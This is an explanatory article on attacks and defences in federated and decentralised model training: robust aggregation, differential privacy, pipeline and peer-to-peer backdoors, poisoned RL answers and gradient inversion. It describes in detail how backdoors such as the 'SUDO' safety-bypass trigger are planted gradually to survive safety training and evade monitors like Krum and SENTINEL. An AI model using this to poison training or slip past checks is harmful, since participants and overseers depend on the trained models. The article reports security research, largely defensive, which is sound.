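Suppose four honest participants want to change a weight by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and an attacker sends 8.9. The attacker's value raises the average from 0.275 to 2.

The median is the middle value, 0.3. A trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 0.33. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed both rules for whole models, where the server applies them to each weight separately.

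Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects the update with the closest neighbours. If there are n participants and the server is set to allow for up to f attackers, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. With n = 5 and f = 1, it uses two neighbours. The value 0.2 is 0.1 away from both 0.1 and 0.3, so its score is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The other honest values score 0.05, 0.05 and 0.13, and the attacker's value scores about 145. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, here 0.2, and discards the rest. In a real model, it compares whole updates and adopts all of one participant's weights.

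Krum counts only the nearest neighbours because two attackers could otherwise work together. One would send an extreme update to move the centre of all the updates away from the honest ones, and the other would send an update at the new centre, which would have the lowest total distance to the others.

The median works only if fewer than half of the participants are attackers. The trimmed mean can handle as many attackers as the number of values it cuts from each end, which must also be fewer than half. Krum requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of attackers, so it tolerates three attackers among ten participants or eight among twenty.

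"Tolerates" means that the attackers' effect has a limit, not that it is zero. Suppose m participants have n examples each, and a share α of them are malicious. Yin and colleagues proved that for certain well-behaved learning problems, the error with a trimmed mean is roughly proportional to

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

The first term is the error the attackers add, and the second is the usual error of learning from nm examples. No rule can do fundamentally better on these problems. But the proof assumes that all examples come from the same source and that the gradients follow a fairly regular distribution. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that under weaker assumptions, the attackers' part of the error can be √d times the best achievable, where d is the number of weights, or 1,000 times for a model with a million weights.

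### When honest participants differ

Real participants seldom have similar data. Suppose five hospitals train a model together, and one weight matters only for a disease that two of them treat. Their updates for this weight are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.28, but the median is 0, so the model learns nothing about the disease. Taking the median excludes the updates of two hospitals with unusual patients just as it would exclude those of two attackers.

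*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) measured this loss of accuracy on an image classifier trained by 1,000 participants whose data differed. Accuracy was 86.6% with plain averaging, clipping or a trimmed mean, 84.2% with the median, and 46.9% with Krum. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates chosen by Krum's method, reached 86.2%.

An attack also has more room when honest participants send different values. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for a weight, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the weight moves in the wrong direction even though the attackers are in the minority and the median came from an honest participant.

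*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) puts a number on this for a slightly modified Krum. The squared distance between Krum's choice and the honest average is at most κ times the honest updates' own spread (their average squared distance from that average), where

κ = 6 × (1 + f / (n − 2f))

With ten participants, κ is 6.75 for one attacker and 18 for four. Even 18 times the spread of the honest updates is a small error if they are nearly identical, but the guarantee is weak if they vary widely.

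### Small changes that look normal

An attacker can make use of this spread without sending anything unusual. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, calculate how far attackers can go if honest values follow a normal distribution. Suppose 24 of 50 participants are malicious and all send the same value, somewhat above the honest average. They need 26 for a majority, so they need two honest participants to send even higher values by chance. Two out of 50 is 4%, and 96% of a normal distribution lies below 1.75 standard deviations above the average. If the attackers send that value for every weight, it probably becomes the median. (Only 26 of the participants are honest, so a limit of about 1.4 would be more accurate. The experiments stayed at or below 1.5.)

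The same values can defeat Krum. In a model with a million weights, every honest update is far from the average in some weights. An update that is slightly off in every weight can be closer to the others overall than any honest one, in which case Krum selects it.

The table shows results for an image classifier trained by 51 participants, which reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. In the sabotage test, about 20% of the participants shifted every weight by one standard deviation. In the backdoor test, 24% trained the model to give a fixed answer whenever an image had a bright square in the corner, and kept their changes within 0.2 standard deviations. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates and then takes their trimmed mean. It is designed to withstand attackers who make up less than a quarter of the participants.

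| Aggregation rule | Accuracy lost to sabotage, as a share of normal accuracy | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |

Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the attackers' values with everyone else's, whereas Krum adopts a malicious update undiluted. With Krum, accuracy fell by a third even when only 5% of participants were malicious. Averaging still isn't safe, because the attackers could have one participant send a huge update in case the server uses averaging. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) found the same weakness in Krum, which selected the update of a single attacker among ten participants in 26 of 40 rounds.

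In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that any filter of this kind must leave a gap, because the model can't learn unless the filter accepts some updates. They propose using a filter to stop large deviations, then having the server briefly train the combined model on its own clean data to erase small ones. They tested this against an attacker who sees all the honest updates before sending any. The attacker defeated 13 existing defences by controlling between one and four of 20 participants, but did not defeat any of the three best combinations of filter and training. The method does require the server to have clean data. In one image experiment it had 2,000 examples, about as many as an average participant.

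### When the server can't see the updates

All of these defences require the server to examine individual updates. But an update can reveal private data, so some systems use secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates. Suppose Alice's update is 3 and Bob's is 5, and they secretly agree on the random number 40. Alice adds it and sends 43, while Bob subtracts it and sends −35. The server can't learn anything about either update from one number alone, but the two add up to 8, the correct total. With many participants, each pair agrees on such a number, and a backup procedure repairs the total if someone drops out.

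With secure aggregation, the server can't take a median of the updates, run Krum or clip an individual update. It can ask participants to clip their own updates, but an attacker won't comply. According to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and can't keep malicious updates out.

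A possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each participant could prove that their hidden update is no longer than the cap, though this wouldn't show that its content is harmless. Sun and colleagues suggested such proofs in 2019 but noted that nobody yet knew how to do them efficiently. The 2026 work on watermarking still describes a trade-off between strong proofs and the computing they require from participants, which is why practical systems prove only simple statements.

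*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses such proofs to check the server instead. Each participant publishes a commitment to its update, which is a code that fixes the update's value without revealing it. The server compares the updates, excludes any that point in an unusual direction, averages the rest, and proves that it did each step correctly. This should expose a server that adds its own backdoor to the average.

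### Differential privacy

Clipping and noise can also give a mathematical guarantee. Training is differentially private at the level of participants if, for every participant B and every set S of possible models,

P(model in S, with B) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, without B) + δ

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. Here ε and δ are small numbers that the operator chooses. If both are zero, the probabilities are equal and B has no influence on the model at all, which is noninterference. But then nobody else has any influence either, and the model learns nothing from its participants. Differential privacy permits a little interference and limits how much.

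Suppose ε is 0.5 and δ is small enough to ignore. If training without B would produce a model with a certain backdoor 1% of the time, training with B can produce one at most e^0.5 × 1% ≈ 1.65% of the time, whatever B sends.

*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) showed how to limit one participant's influence in federated averaging. The server picks participants at random, clips each update to a maximum size, averages the updates and adds random noise. Clipping limits how far one participant can shift the average, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to distinguish from chance. If the maximum size is 1, one participant can shift the average by at most 0.1 in a group of ten and 0.0001 in a group of 10,000. The noise has to be proportional to this shift, so large groups need much less of it.

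The guarantee weakens quickly when attackers work together. For k participants, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), and the δ term grows too. With ε at 0.5, four attackers could raise the 1% in the example to 7.4%. For ten attackers the formula gives 148%, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 100%.

*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) uses this formula to work out how many attackers a particular prediction can withstand. If δ is negligible, k attackers can't change the model's top answer as long as

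k < ln(p₁ / p₂) / (2ε)

where p₁ and p₂ are the model's confidence in its first and second choices, averaged over many random training runs. With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 2.9, so the prediction is safe from two attackers.

Clipping and noise can make a model less accurate. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round. Sufficiently strict clipping and heavy noise defeated it, but made the model much worse at its main task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) compared defences on a model trained on Reddit comments. With clipping alone, three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time. When participants also added enough noise for a formal guarantee, the rates fell to between 43% and 55%. On another task, a guarantee of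 this kind reduced ordinary accuracy to 62%, significantly lower than with clipping.

Many systems therefore add only a little noise, as Sun and colleagues did. This can weaken some backdoors with little harm to the main task, but it provides no meaningful guarantee. The rare-word backdoor still worked about 75% of the time even when there was enough noise to noticeably disrupt the main task.

### How many attackers are realistic?

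Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that most of this research assumes attackers who could not exist in practice. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker controlling 25% of participants would need 250 million phones. The researchers consider 0.01% a realistic maximum for attackers who manipulate updates directly, because they have to break into each device, and 0.1% for attackers who can only feed false data to a phone. Even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's price of $25 each. Anyone able to take over that many phones could make money more easily through bank fraud or ransomware.

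At these levels, false data reduced the accuracy of three models by 0.1 to 2 percentage points, even with plain averaging. Manipulated updates reduced it by 3.7 to 10 points, but clipping and other simple defences kept the loss below one point in most settings, even when 1% of participants were malicious. In training among banks or hospitals, false data had no effect. According to the paper, manipulated updates are unlikely there because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software.

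These results cover only attacks that make a model worse in general. They don't show that the same defences stop backdoors, which are meant to leave general accuracy intact. The paper also assumes that the operator keeps out fake accounts.

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) disputes the assumption about fake accounts, since an attacker can simulate many phones on a laptop instead of breaking into real ones. The paper's attack chooses a random direction, up or down, for each weight and pushes the weight that way in every round. Earlier attacks kept changing direction, so much of their effect cancelled out, whereas small pushes in the same direction accumulate even if the server clips them. The attacker needs only the shared model, which the server sends to every participant. If the model moves in the chosen directions no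 more than chance would explain, the server is probably filtering out the malicious updates, so the attacker makes them smaller.

In tests of eight defences and plain averaging on five datasets, the attack made the final model about as bad as random guessing, or worse, in 29 of the 45 combinations. But it used 240 fake participants for 1,200 real ones. The same ratio on Gboard would require 200 million fake phones, so the attack is a much greater danger to a small service that lets anyone join.

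Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested backdoors under more realistic conditions. Between 1 and 10 of the 100 participants were malicious, and their devices differed in data, speed and connection. Each round, the server picked ten participants at random and took a plain average of their updates. The attackers did not scale up their updates because doing so noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs, contrary to what Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported.

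Several attacks that looked strong in idealised tests became weak or erratic, especially on tables of purchases and hospital records. One succeeded on the purchase data only at a setting where the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would notice. But several backdoors still worked well on images, film reviews and news articles. Companies mostly use plain averaging, which all nine industrial platforms in the study's survey offered. Only two of the platforms offered a rule designed to resist poisoning, and four offered secure aggregation.

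### Evidence from language models

Honest participants can pick up poisoned data elsewhere, in which case arguments about the cost of hijacking phones don't apply. Zhao and colleagues cite estimates that an attacker can plant such data for 100 dollars or less. In their tests, Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, both kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data. When more than half had it, both defences failed because the poisoned updates had become the normal ones. A third defence, FoundationFL, failed to stop the backdoor even when fewer than half had poisoned data.

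Krum's success is only partly reassuring because the participants in the main experiments all had similar data, which is the situation Krum is designed for. The poisoned updates were also easiest to recognise early in training. Once a participant's copy of the model had learned the backdoor, its updates looked much like the other participants' updates.

Attacks on a model's safety training may be harder to filter. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* points out that harmful and ordinary examples both teach a model to follow instructions and answer in detail, so their updates are similar. The attack that taught a model to refuse certain questions can also work with small updates. The server would have to check the product of an adapter's two matrices to catch the attack by Dong and colleagues.

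Evidence on defences for large language models is still scarce. Most of the proofs and experiments concern small image classifiers, and *FedGraph* (October 2026) described backdoors in federated fine-tuning as underexplored.

### Separate adapters

The server can also limit how many participants influence each model. It divides them into groups, trains a model for each group, and has the models vote on every answer. Suppose eight of ten models vote for one answer and two for another. Each attacker can corrupt only one group's model, so two attackers can at most change the vote to six against four, and the answer stays the same. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison, such a system was 74.2% accurate, compared with 86.6% for a single shared model, because each group's model learns from less data.

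Strict isolation puts each participant in a group of one. Everyone uses the same frozen model, and each participant trains an adapter that nobody else's requests use. Since the shared layers never change and each adapter depends on only one participant's data, no participant's update can reach another. A server can store many adapters in little space, but it has to keep a separate KV cache for each. Anything the developer trained into the frozen model still affects every participant.

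In personalisation, by contrast, participants first train a shared model and then adjust their own copies. A poisoned update still reaches every copy, and the adjustments may not remove it.

With separate adapters, participants no longer learn from one another. Yin and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how much this increases their error. A participant who trains alone on n examples has an error proportional to 1/√n. With 100 participants, ten of them malicious, a trimmed mean gives (0.1 + 0.1)/√n, about a fifth as much. With ten participants and one attacker, it gives about 0.42/√n. So if everyone has similar data and the attackers only want to make the model less accurate, joining is better than training alone, even with some attackers. However, the formula doesn't measure whether the model has a backdoor, and a hospital whose patients are very different from everyone else's may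 lose little by keeping its adapter separate.

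## What changes when participants hold different layers or have no central server?

Clipping, medians and Krum all need someone who receives comparable updates from every participant, which some forms of shared training don't provide. If a model is too large for any participant's hardware, each participant may hold only some of its layers. If the participants have no server they all trust, each has to combine its neighbours' updates itself. In some kinds of reinforcement learning, participants exchange generated text instead of updates.

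### Splitting a model by layers

In pipeline parallelism, participants divide the model's layers into consecutive stages. The first stage processes the tokens and sends its output vectors, called activations, to the second, and so on until the last stage computes the loss. Gradients, which measure how the loss depends on each value, then travel the other way. Each stage receives the gradients for its output, uses them to adjust its own weights, and sends the gradients for its input to the previous stage. BigScience's *Petals* uses the same kind of split to let volunteers jointly run and fine-tune existing models with up to 405 billion parameters.

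Suppose Alice, Mallory and Bob each hold one stage, which multiplies its input by a single weight. Their weights are 2, 0.5 and 3. For an input of 1, Alice sends 2 to Mallory, Mallory sends 1 to Bob, and Bob's output is 3. If the right answer is 4, the gradient of the squared error at the output is 2 × (3 − 4) = −2. The gradient for Bob's weight is −2 × 1 = −2, so he raises the weight slightly. He sends −2 × 3 = −6 back to Mallory, who sends −6 × 0.5 = −3 back to Alice.

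If Mallory sends Bob −1 instead of 1, the output is −3 and the gradient at the output is −14. The gradient for Bob's weight is −14 × −1 = 14, so he lowers the weight when he should raise it. He sends −42 back, and even if Mallory handles this number honestly, Alice receives −21 instead of −3. If Mallory instead sends Bob the correct activation and only gives Alice a false gradient, Bob's update is unaffected. In a longer pipeline, a corrupted activation distorts the output of every later stage and the gradients of all stages, while a corrupted gradient affects only the updates of earlier stages.

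Participants can't use a median to compare Alice's update with Bob's, because the two updates are for different layers. Large projects run several copies of each stage and could compare their updates. However, Bob honestly calculated his bad update from a false input, so a filter might exclude him instead of Mallory.

### A backdoor from the middle of a pipeline

Someone who holds a middle stage can also plant a backdoor. In one experiment from *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split Llama 3.2 1B Instruct into four stages of four layers each and gave the attacker the second stage. The participants were fine-tuning the model on conversations about finance, and the attacker never saw the prompts or replies as text.

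The attacker prepared by taking the same public model and training only the four layers of the second stage. These layers learned to make the model answer harmful requests if the prompt ended with the word "SUDO", and to refuse them otherwise. Subtracting the original weights from the result gave a change v that carried the backdoor. During the shared training, the attacker added a tenth of this change every 25 steps, ten times in all:

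new weights of stage 2 = current weights of stage 2 + 0.1 × v

A separate safety model, Llama Guard 3 8B, then classified the replies to harmful requests that had not appeared in training. It rated about 80% of the replies safe after fine-tuning without an attack, but only 6% after the attack when the prompt contained the trigger. The loss on the finance data was almost the same in both cases, so the other participants would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

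The researchers then trained the finished model to refuse harmful requests, but the trigger still worked for more than 60% of those requests. In a comparison run where the attacker had added all of v at the start, the same safety training removed the backdoor. Adding v in small steps therefore made the backdoor more durable as well as less conspicuous.

This result comes from one small model and one dataset. Each stage had only one copy, so averaging didn't dilute the attacker's changes. The attacker also has to know the original model and which layers they will hold. Knowing the model is easy when participants fine-tune a public one, and an attacker who doesn't know their layers in advance can prepare a change for every possible stage.

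### Checking the messages between stages

A second participant could repeat every calculation and compare the results, but this would halve the speed of training. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, propose a cheaper check. All messages between stages pass through trusted computers called verifiers, which keep a running average of the activations and gradients at each stage:

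new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × mean of the current messages

In most of the experiments, β was 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients. At 0.9, if the running average for some number is 2 and the current mean is 3, the average rises only to 2.1, so a sudden attack can't move it far.

The verifier uses four metrics to measure how far each message is from the running average, and looks for unusual values. Suppose the median of the recent distances is 0.10 and the middle half lie between 0.08 and 0.12, a range of 0.04. A standard statistical rule flags anything more than 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.06 from the median. SENTINEL adjusts the factor of 1.5 to keep false alarms rare. It bans a worker after five violations, or immediately for an extreme one. When it flags a worker, it also alerts the verifiers of later stages to expected strange values, so that they don't flag honest workers who received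 corrupted input.

The main tests split a Llama-style model with 0.6 billion parameters into 16 stages and trained eight copies of each stage, using 128 workers in total. A quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

| What the attackers sent | Attackers caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations of zero | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
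| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations with added noise | 92% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients replaced by noise of normal size | 79% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Gradients with plus and minus reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped at random | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

Across more than 75 attack setups, SENTINEL mostly detected the attacks that would have done the most damage. The attacks it missed still did some damage, since a rise in loss from 3.82 to 3.99 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 16% less probability. Detection was less reliable on larger models. With 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, SENTINEL detected 69% of the attackers, though the final loss was only 0.05 higher than without an attack. In one test with 1.2 billion parameters, most of the workers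 it flagged were honest.

SENTINEL assumes that fewer than half of the workers at each stage are malicious, that the first and last stages are honest, and that only honest workers take part in the first 1,000 steps or so. The verifiers must also be trustworthy, so the organiser would have to run them. Each verifier needs only ordinary processors and costs an estimated 15 cents an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker with a graphics processor.

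Dolatabadi and colleagues designed the system to resist sabotage. They list backdoors, theft of private data and participants who do little work as separate problems. The attack by Ersoy and colleagues might well get past the system, because the attacker sends the true output of altered layers and alters them gradually, and the running average adapts to gradual change. Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove that undetected attackers can move training only a limited distance from a good solution, but the proof concerns the loss and does not cover backdoors.

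### Averaging with neighbours

Participants that can each run the whole model may still want to avoid a central server. In decentralised fine-tuning, each participant trains an adapter, sends it to a few neighbours in a network, and averages the adapters it receives with its own. One participant's data can then influence participants that have no direct contact with it.

A backdoor can also reach participants who aren't directly connected to the attacker. Suppose Mallory is connected to Alice, and Alice to Bob. One weight is 1 in Mallory's backdoored adapter and 0 in the other two. In each round, Alice and Bob average their own value with those they receive, while Mallory ignores what she receives and always sends 1. After the first round, Alice has (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.33 and Bob still has 0. After the second, Alice has (1 + 0.33 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.44 and Bob has (0.33 + 0) / 2 ≈ 0.17, although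 he has never received anything from Mallory. If nothing in Alice's and Bob's own data opposed the change, both would eventually approach 1.

Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured how a backdoor spreads in a network of 16 participants with three neighbours each. One participant trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic" and discarded its neighbours' adapters. Poisoned examples made up 15% or 30% of its data, and the others trained on none. After 24 rounds, the attacker's neighbours refused 48% to 63% of requests with the trigger, depending on the model and dataset. In one setting, the worst-affected honest participant refused 78% on average over three runs, compared with about 5% without an attacker. Refusals in that setting stayed near the normal rate for the first 12 rounds, so a participant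 testing its adapter halfway through would not have detected the backdoor.

Each participant sees only three other adapters, too few to recognise an outlier reliably. The researchers' defence, CHORUS, instead tests how each adapter behaves. The receiver loads a neighbour's adapter and gives it three worked examples, one of which pairs a random word such as "Placid" with a refusal, then asks a question containing the same word. Backdoored adapters copy the refusal much more readily than clean ones, even though "Placid" is not the attacker's trigger. If an adapter refuses more than 25% of 30 such prompts, the receiver votes against it. Everyone who received that adapter votes, and the majority decides.

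CHORUS also looks for a refusal that the adapter has memorised. It collects phrases that the adapter keeps producing and measures how much more probable each phrase becomes when the prompt contains it as an example. For a phrase y, let Δ be the average rise in log-probability per token. The receiver calculates

r = Δ for the neighbour's adapter / Δ for the receiver's own adapter

and rejects the neighbour's adapter if r is below 0.1 for any phrase. An ordinary adapter learns from the example, so the phrase becomes much more probable. A backdoored adapter already knows the phrase, so the example hardly matters. For the attacker's refusal, Δ was 1.07 in an honest adapter and −0.08 in the attacker's, which gives a ratio of −0.07. Phrases that the receiver's own adapter also knows well don't count.

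The table compares CHORUS with AlignIns, a defence that screens for adapters whose weights differ from the others, and with an ideal defence given the attacker's identity. The first four numeric columns show how often the attacker's neighbours refused requests containing the trigger.

| Model and dataset | No defence | AlignIns | CHORUS | Ideal defence | Honest adapters rejected by AlignIns | Honest adapters rejected by CHORUS |
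|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 48.2% | 23.0% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 37.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 35.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.7% | 4.7% |

CHORUS rejected all of the attacker's adapters in every round. It needed both tests to do this, since each alone missed 8% to 10% of them. An attacker who knew the random words could train an adapter to pass the refusal test in later rounds, but the memory test still caught it. That result comes from a single run.

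The main drawback of CHORUS is that training took three to four times as long. The votes and phrases added only 404 bytes to each 80-megabyte adapter. CHORUS also requires most of each participant's neighbours to be honest, so a participant with three neighbours can have at most one attacker among them. Biswas and colleagues tested only backdoors that cause refusals. The refusal test can't detect backdoors that suppress refusals, like the "SUDO" trigger, and it isn't clear whether the memory test would, because such a backdoor has no single fixed reply to memorise.

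### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can spread a bad habit without anyone sharing weights. In a common method called GRPO, a model writes several answers to each question, and a program rewards the correct ones. Each answer then receives a score, its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of four answers are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the others. Generating answers takes a lot of computing, but the text is small enough to send easily over the internet, so participants can divide the generation, exchange answers and each update their own model.

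An attacker can exploit the fact that all tokens in an answer share one score. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) had an attacker submit correct solutions to school mathematics problems with the words "All hail to the thief" at the start of the reasoning. The program checked only the format and the final answer, so it gave these solutions full reward, and the honest models learned the phrase along with the mathematics. In most tests, one of four participants was malicious, and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers tried two defences. In one, the receiver rejects an answer if any token is not among the 50 that its own model ranks as most likely at that point. In the other, a 14-billion-parameter language model judges each answer.

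| What the attacker taught | Effect on honest models | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| To insert an irrelevant phrase | Nearly 100% of answers within 40 training steps | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| To load a code library that an attacker could control | Over 50% of programs | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| That 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 make 5 | About 90% of such sums | Failed | Effect faded after about 50 steps |
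| To write needlessly long answers | Answers more than twice as long | Failed | Failed |

The token check misses the false sum because "5" is a fairly likely token after "2 + 2 =". It misses the long answers because the shared model wrote them. The attacker generated 80 answers per question and submitted the longest correct one. The judge also makes mistakes, and in one test it rejected about a quarter of the correct, honest solutions. A larger judge accepted 96% of the honest solutions but also accepted 37% of those with the inserted phrase.

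Attackers benefit if participants choose their own questions, because they can then supply every answer to a question. They can make half the answers poisoned but correct and the other half nonsense, which raises the advantage of the poisoned ones. When everyone answers the same questions, honest answers compete with the poisoned ones, and the attack fails if there are very few attackers.

If everyone has exactly the same model, participants could allow a stricter check by publishing the random seeds they used to pick tokens, so that anyone could regenerate an answer and compare it. This requires arithmetic that gives identical results on different machines, a stronger form of the consistency that batch-invariant kernels provide on one server. The check doesn't work in projects where participants train different models.

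Blagoev and colleagues cite INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model from 2025, as an example of decentralised reinforcement learning in practice. At the time, they knew of no active system that paid its participants. Payment would give people more reason to cheat.

### How large these projects are

Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, seems to be the largest language model trained from scratch over the internet by participants in different places. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues described it as the largest so far in *Covenant-72B* (March 2026), and no larger model appears to have followed by late 2026. Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens and scored 67.1% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training, unlike in two earlier projects, INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) and Consilience (40 billion),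 which admitted only approved participants.

Suitable hardware meant at least eight B200 graphics processors, because each participant held the whole model. This also made updates comparable, and a program called Gauntlet checked whether they lowered the loss on a small sample of text. It tested only some participants in each round and kept a long-term ranking. It also compared each tested update's improvement on the text assigned to that participant with its improvement on other text. Participants who copied someone else's update showed no special improvement on their own text and got a negative score. The system also rescaled updates relative to their median length so that no participant could dominate the average with a very large one.

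These checks make sabotage and free-riding harder, but an update that lowers the loss on ordinary text can still contain a backdoor.

Pipeline training with open participation has reached a smaller scale. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 contributed machines helped train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Most of the machines were consumer graphics processors on ordinary internet connections. The model had seven stages. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run.

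The company behind it, Pluralis, whose researchers also developed SENTINEL, kept considerable control. It ran the first and last stages itself, so contributors never handled the text or computed the loss. A gatekeeper program checked each machine's software package before letting the machine join. A machine that joined with outdated weights had to follow the training for 500 steps before its weights counted. Contributors' machines also shut down after certain faults, such as invalid numbers or repeated failures to exchange weights, but someone who had altered the software could presumably disable the shutdown.

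Copies of the same stage averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps. Only Pluralis's machines calculated the averages, so a contributor could not falsify the result directly. But they used a weighted average, which doesn't by itself prevent model replacement.

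## What do shared gradients reveal about private data?

Participants in federated learning send updates to avoid sharing their data. But they calculate those updates from the data, and whoever receives an update can sometimes reconstruct the text used to produce it. Researchers call this gradient inversion. It doesn't change the model's answers or weights, so the participant whose text leaks sees nothing unusual.

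Early attacks worked by trial and error. As *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes, the attacker starts with random data, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the data until this gradient resembles the real one. This works fairly well for images but badly for text, because words can't be adjusted in small steps. In an example from *DAGER* (2024), one such attack reconstructed "Sarah devoured the cakes in the kitchen last night" as "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night". DAGER used algebra instead and recovered the sentence exactly.

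### Why a gradient contains its inputs

In the first section's model with a single weight, the gradient was −8. This is the input, 2, multiplied by −4, the gradient at the model's output. The same relation holds for a whole layer. If X has one row for each token and the layer computes Y = XW, then

gradient of W = Xᵀ × E

where E contains the output errors, meaning the gradients of the loss with respect to each token's outputs. Every column of the result is a weighted sum of the token vectors, with weights taken from E.

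Suppose a participant trains on a text of two tokens with the vectors (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1), and their output errors are (1, 2, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 2, 1). The gradient then has these four columns:

(1, 1, 3, 0), (2, −1, 3, 3), (1, 2, 4, −1), (−1, 1, −1, −2)

The server has neither the tokens nor the errors, but it can detect that in every column, the third number is twice the first plus the second, and the fourth is the first minus the second. Both token vectors follow the same two rules. Since the server has the model, it also has the vector for every token in the vocabulary and can test each one. For example, (1, 0, 2, 1) passes, but (1, 1, 0, 2) fails because its third number would have to be 3.

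This gradient has rank 2 because its columns all lie in a two-dimensional plane within a four-dimensional space. The rank cannot exceed the number of tokens. If there are fewer tokens than dimensions and the tokens' errors are independent of one another, the true token vectors lie in the space spanned by the columns, and an unrelated vector almost never does. If the text had four or more tokens, the columns could fill all four dimensions, and then every token in the vocabulary would pass.

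### Recovering whole texts

DAGER applies this test to the gradients of the query matrices in the first two attention layers. The vectors that enter the first layer don't yet reflect the surrounding text, so the server can test every token in the vocabulary and list the ones in the participant's batch (the texts used for one update).

The server recovers the order of the tokens from the second layer, whose input vectors also reflect earlier tokens. It takes a possible first token, tries each token on the list as the second, and computes the vector that the second layer would receive. If the vector passes the test, the server keeps that pair and looks for a third token. It can check the start of a text before it knows the rest because no token attends to later ones. With 32 texts and 391 tokens in total, the first test reduced GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 to fewer than 300 possible opening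 tokens, and the second left only the 32 correct ones.

The table shows how well *DAGER* recovered short reviews of films. The score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words the recovered and original texts share, and 100 means they share all of them.

| Model | Dimensions | 1 review | 4 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | – | – | – | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |
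| BERT | 768 | 100 | 66.8 | 37.1 | – | – | – |

The attack on GPT-2 collapses at 64 reviews because together they contain too many tokens for the model's 768 dimensions. Larger models usually have more dimensions, so they leak more. BERT is harder to attack because its tokens also attend to later ones, so the server can't build up a text from the beginning and has to try whole combinations of tokens.

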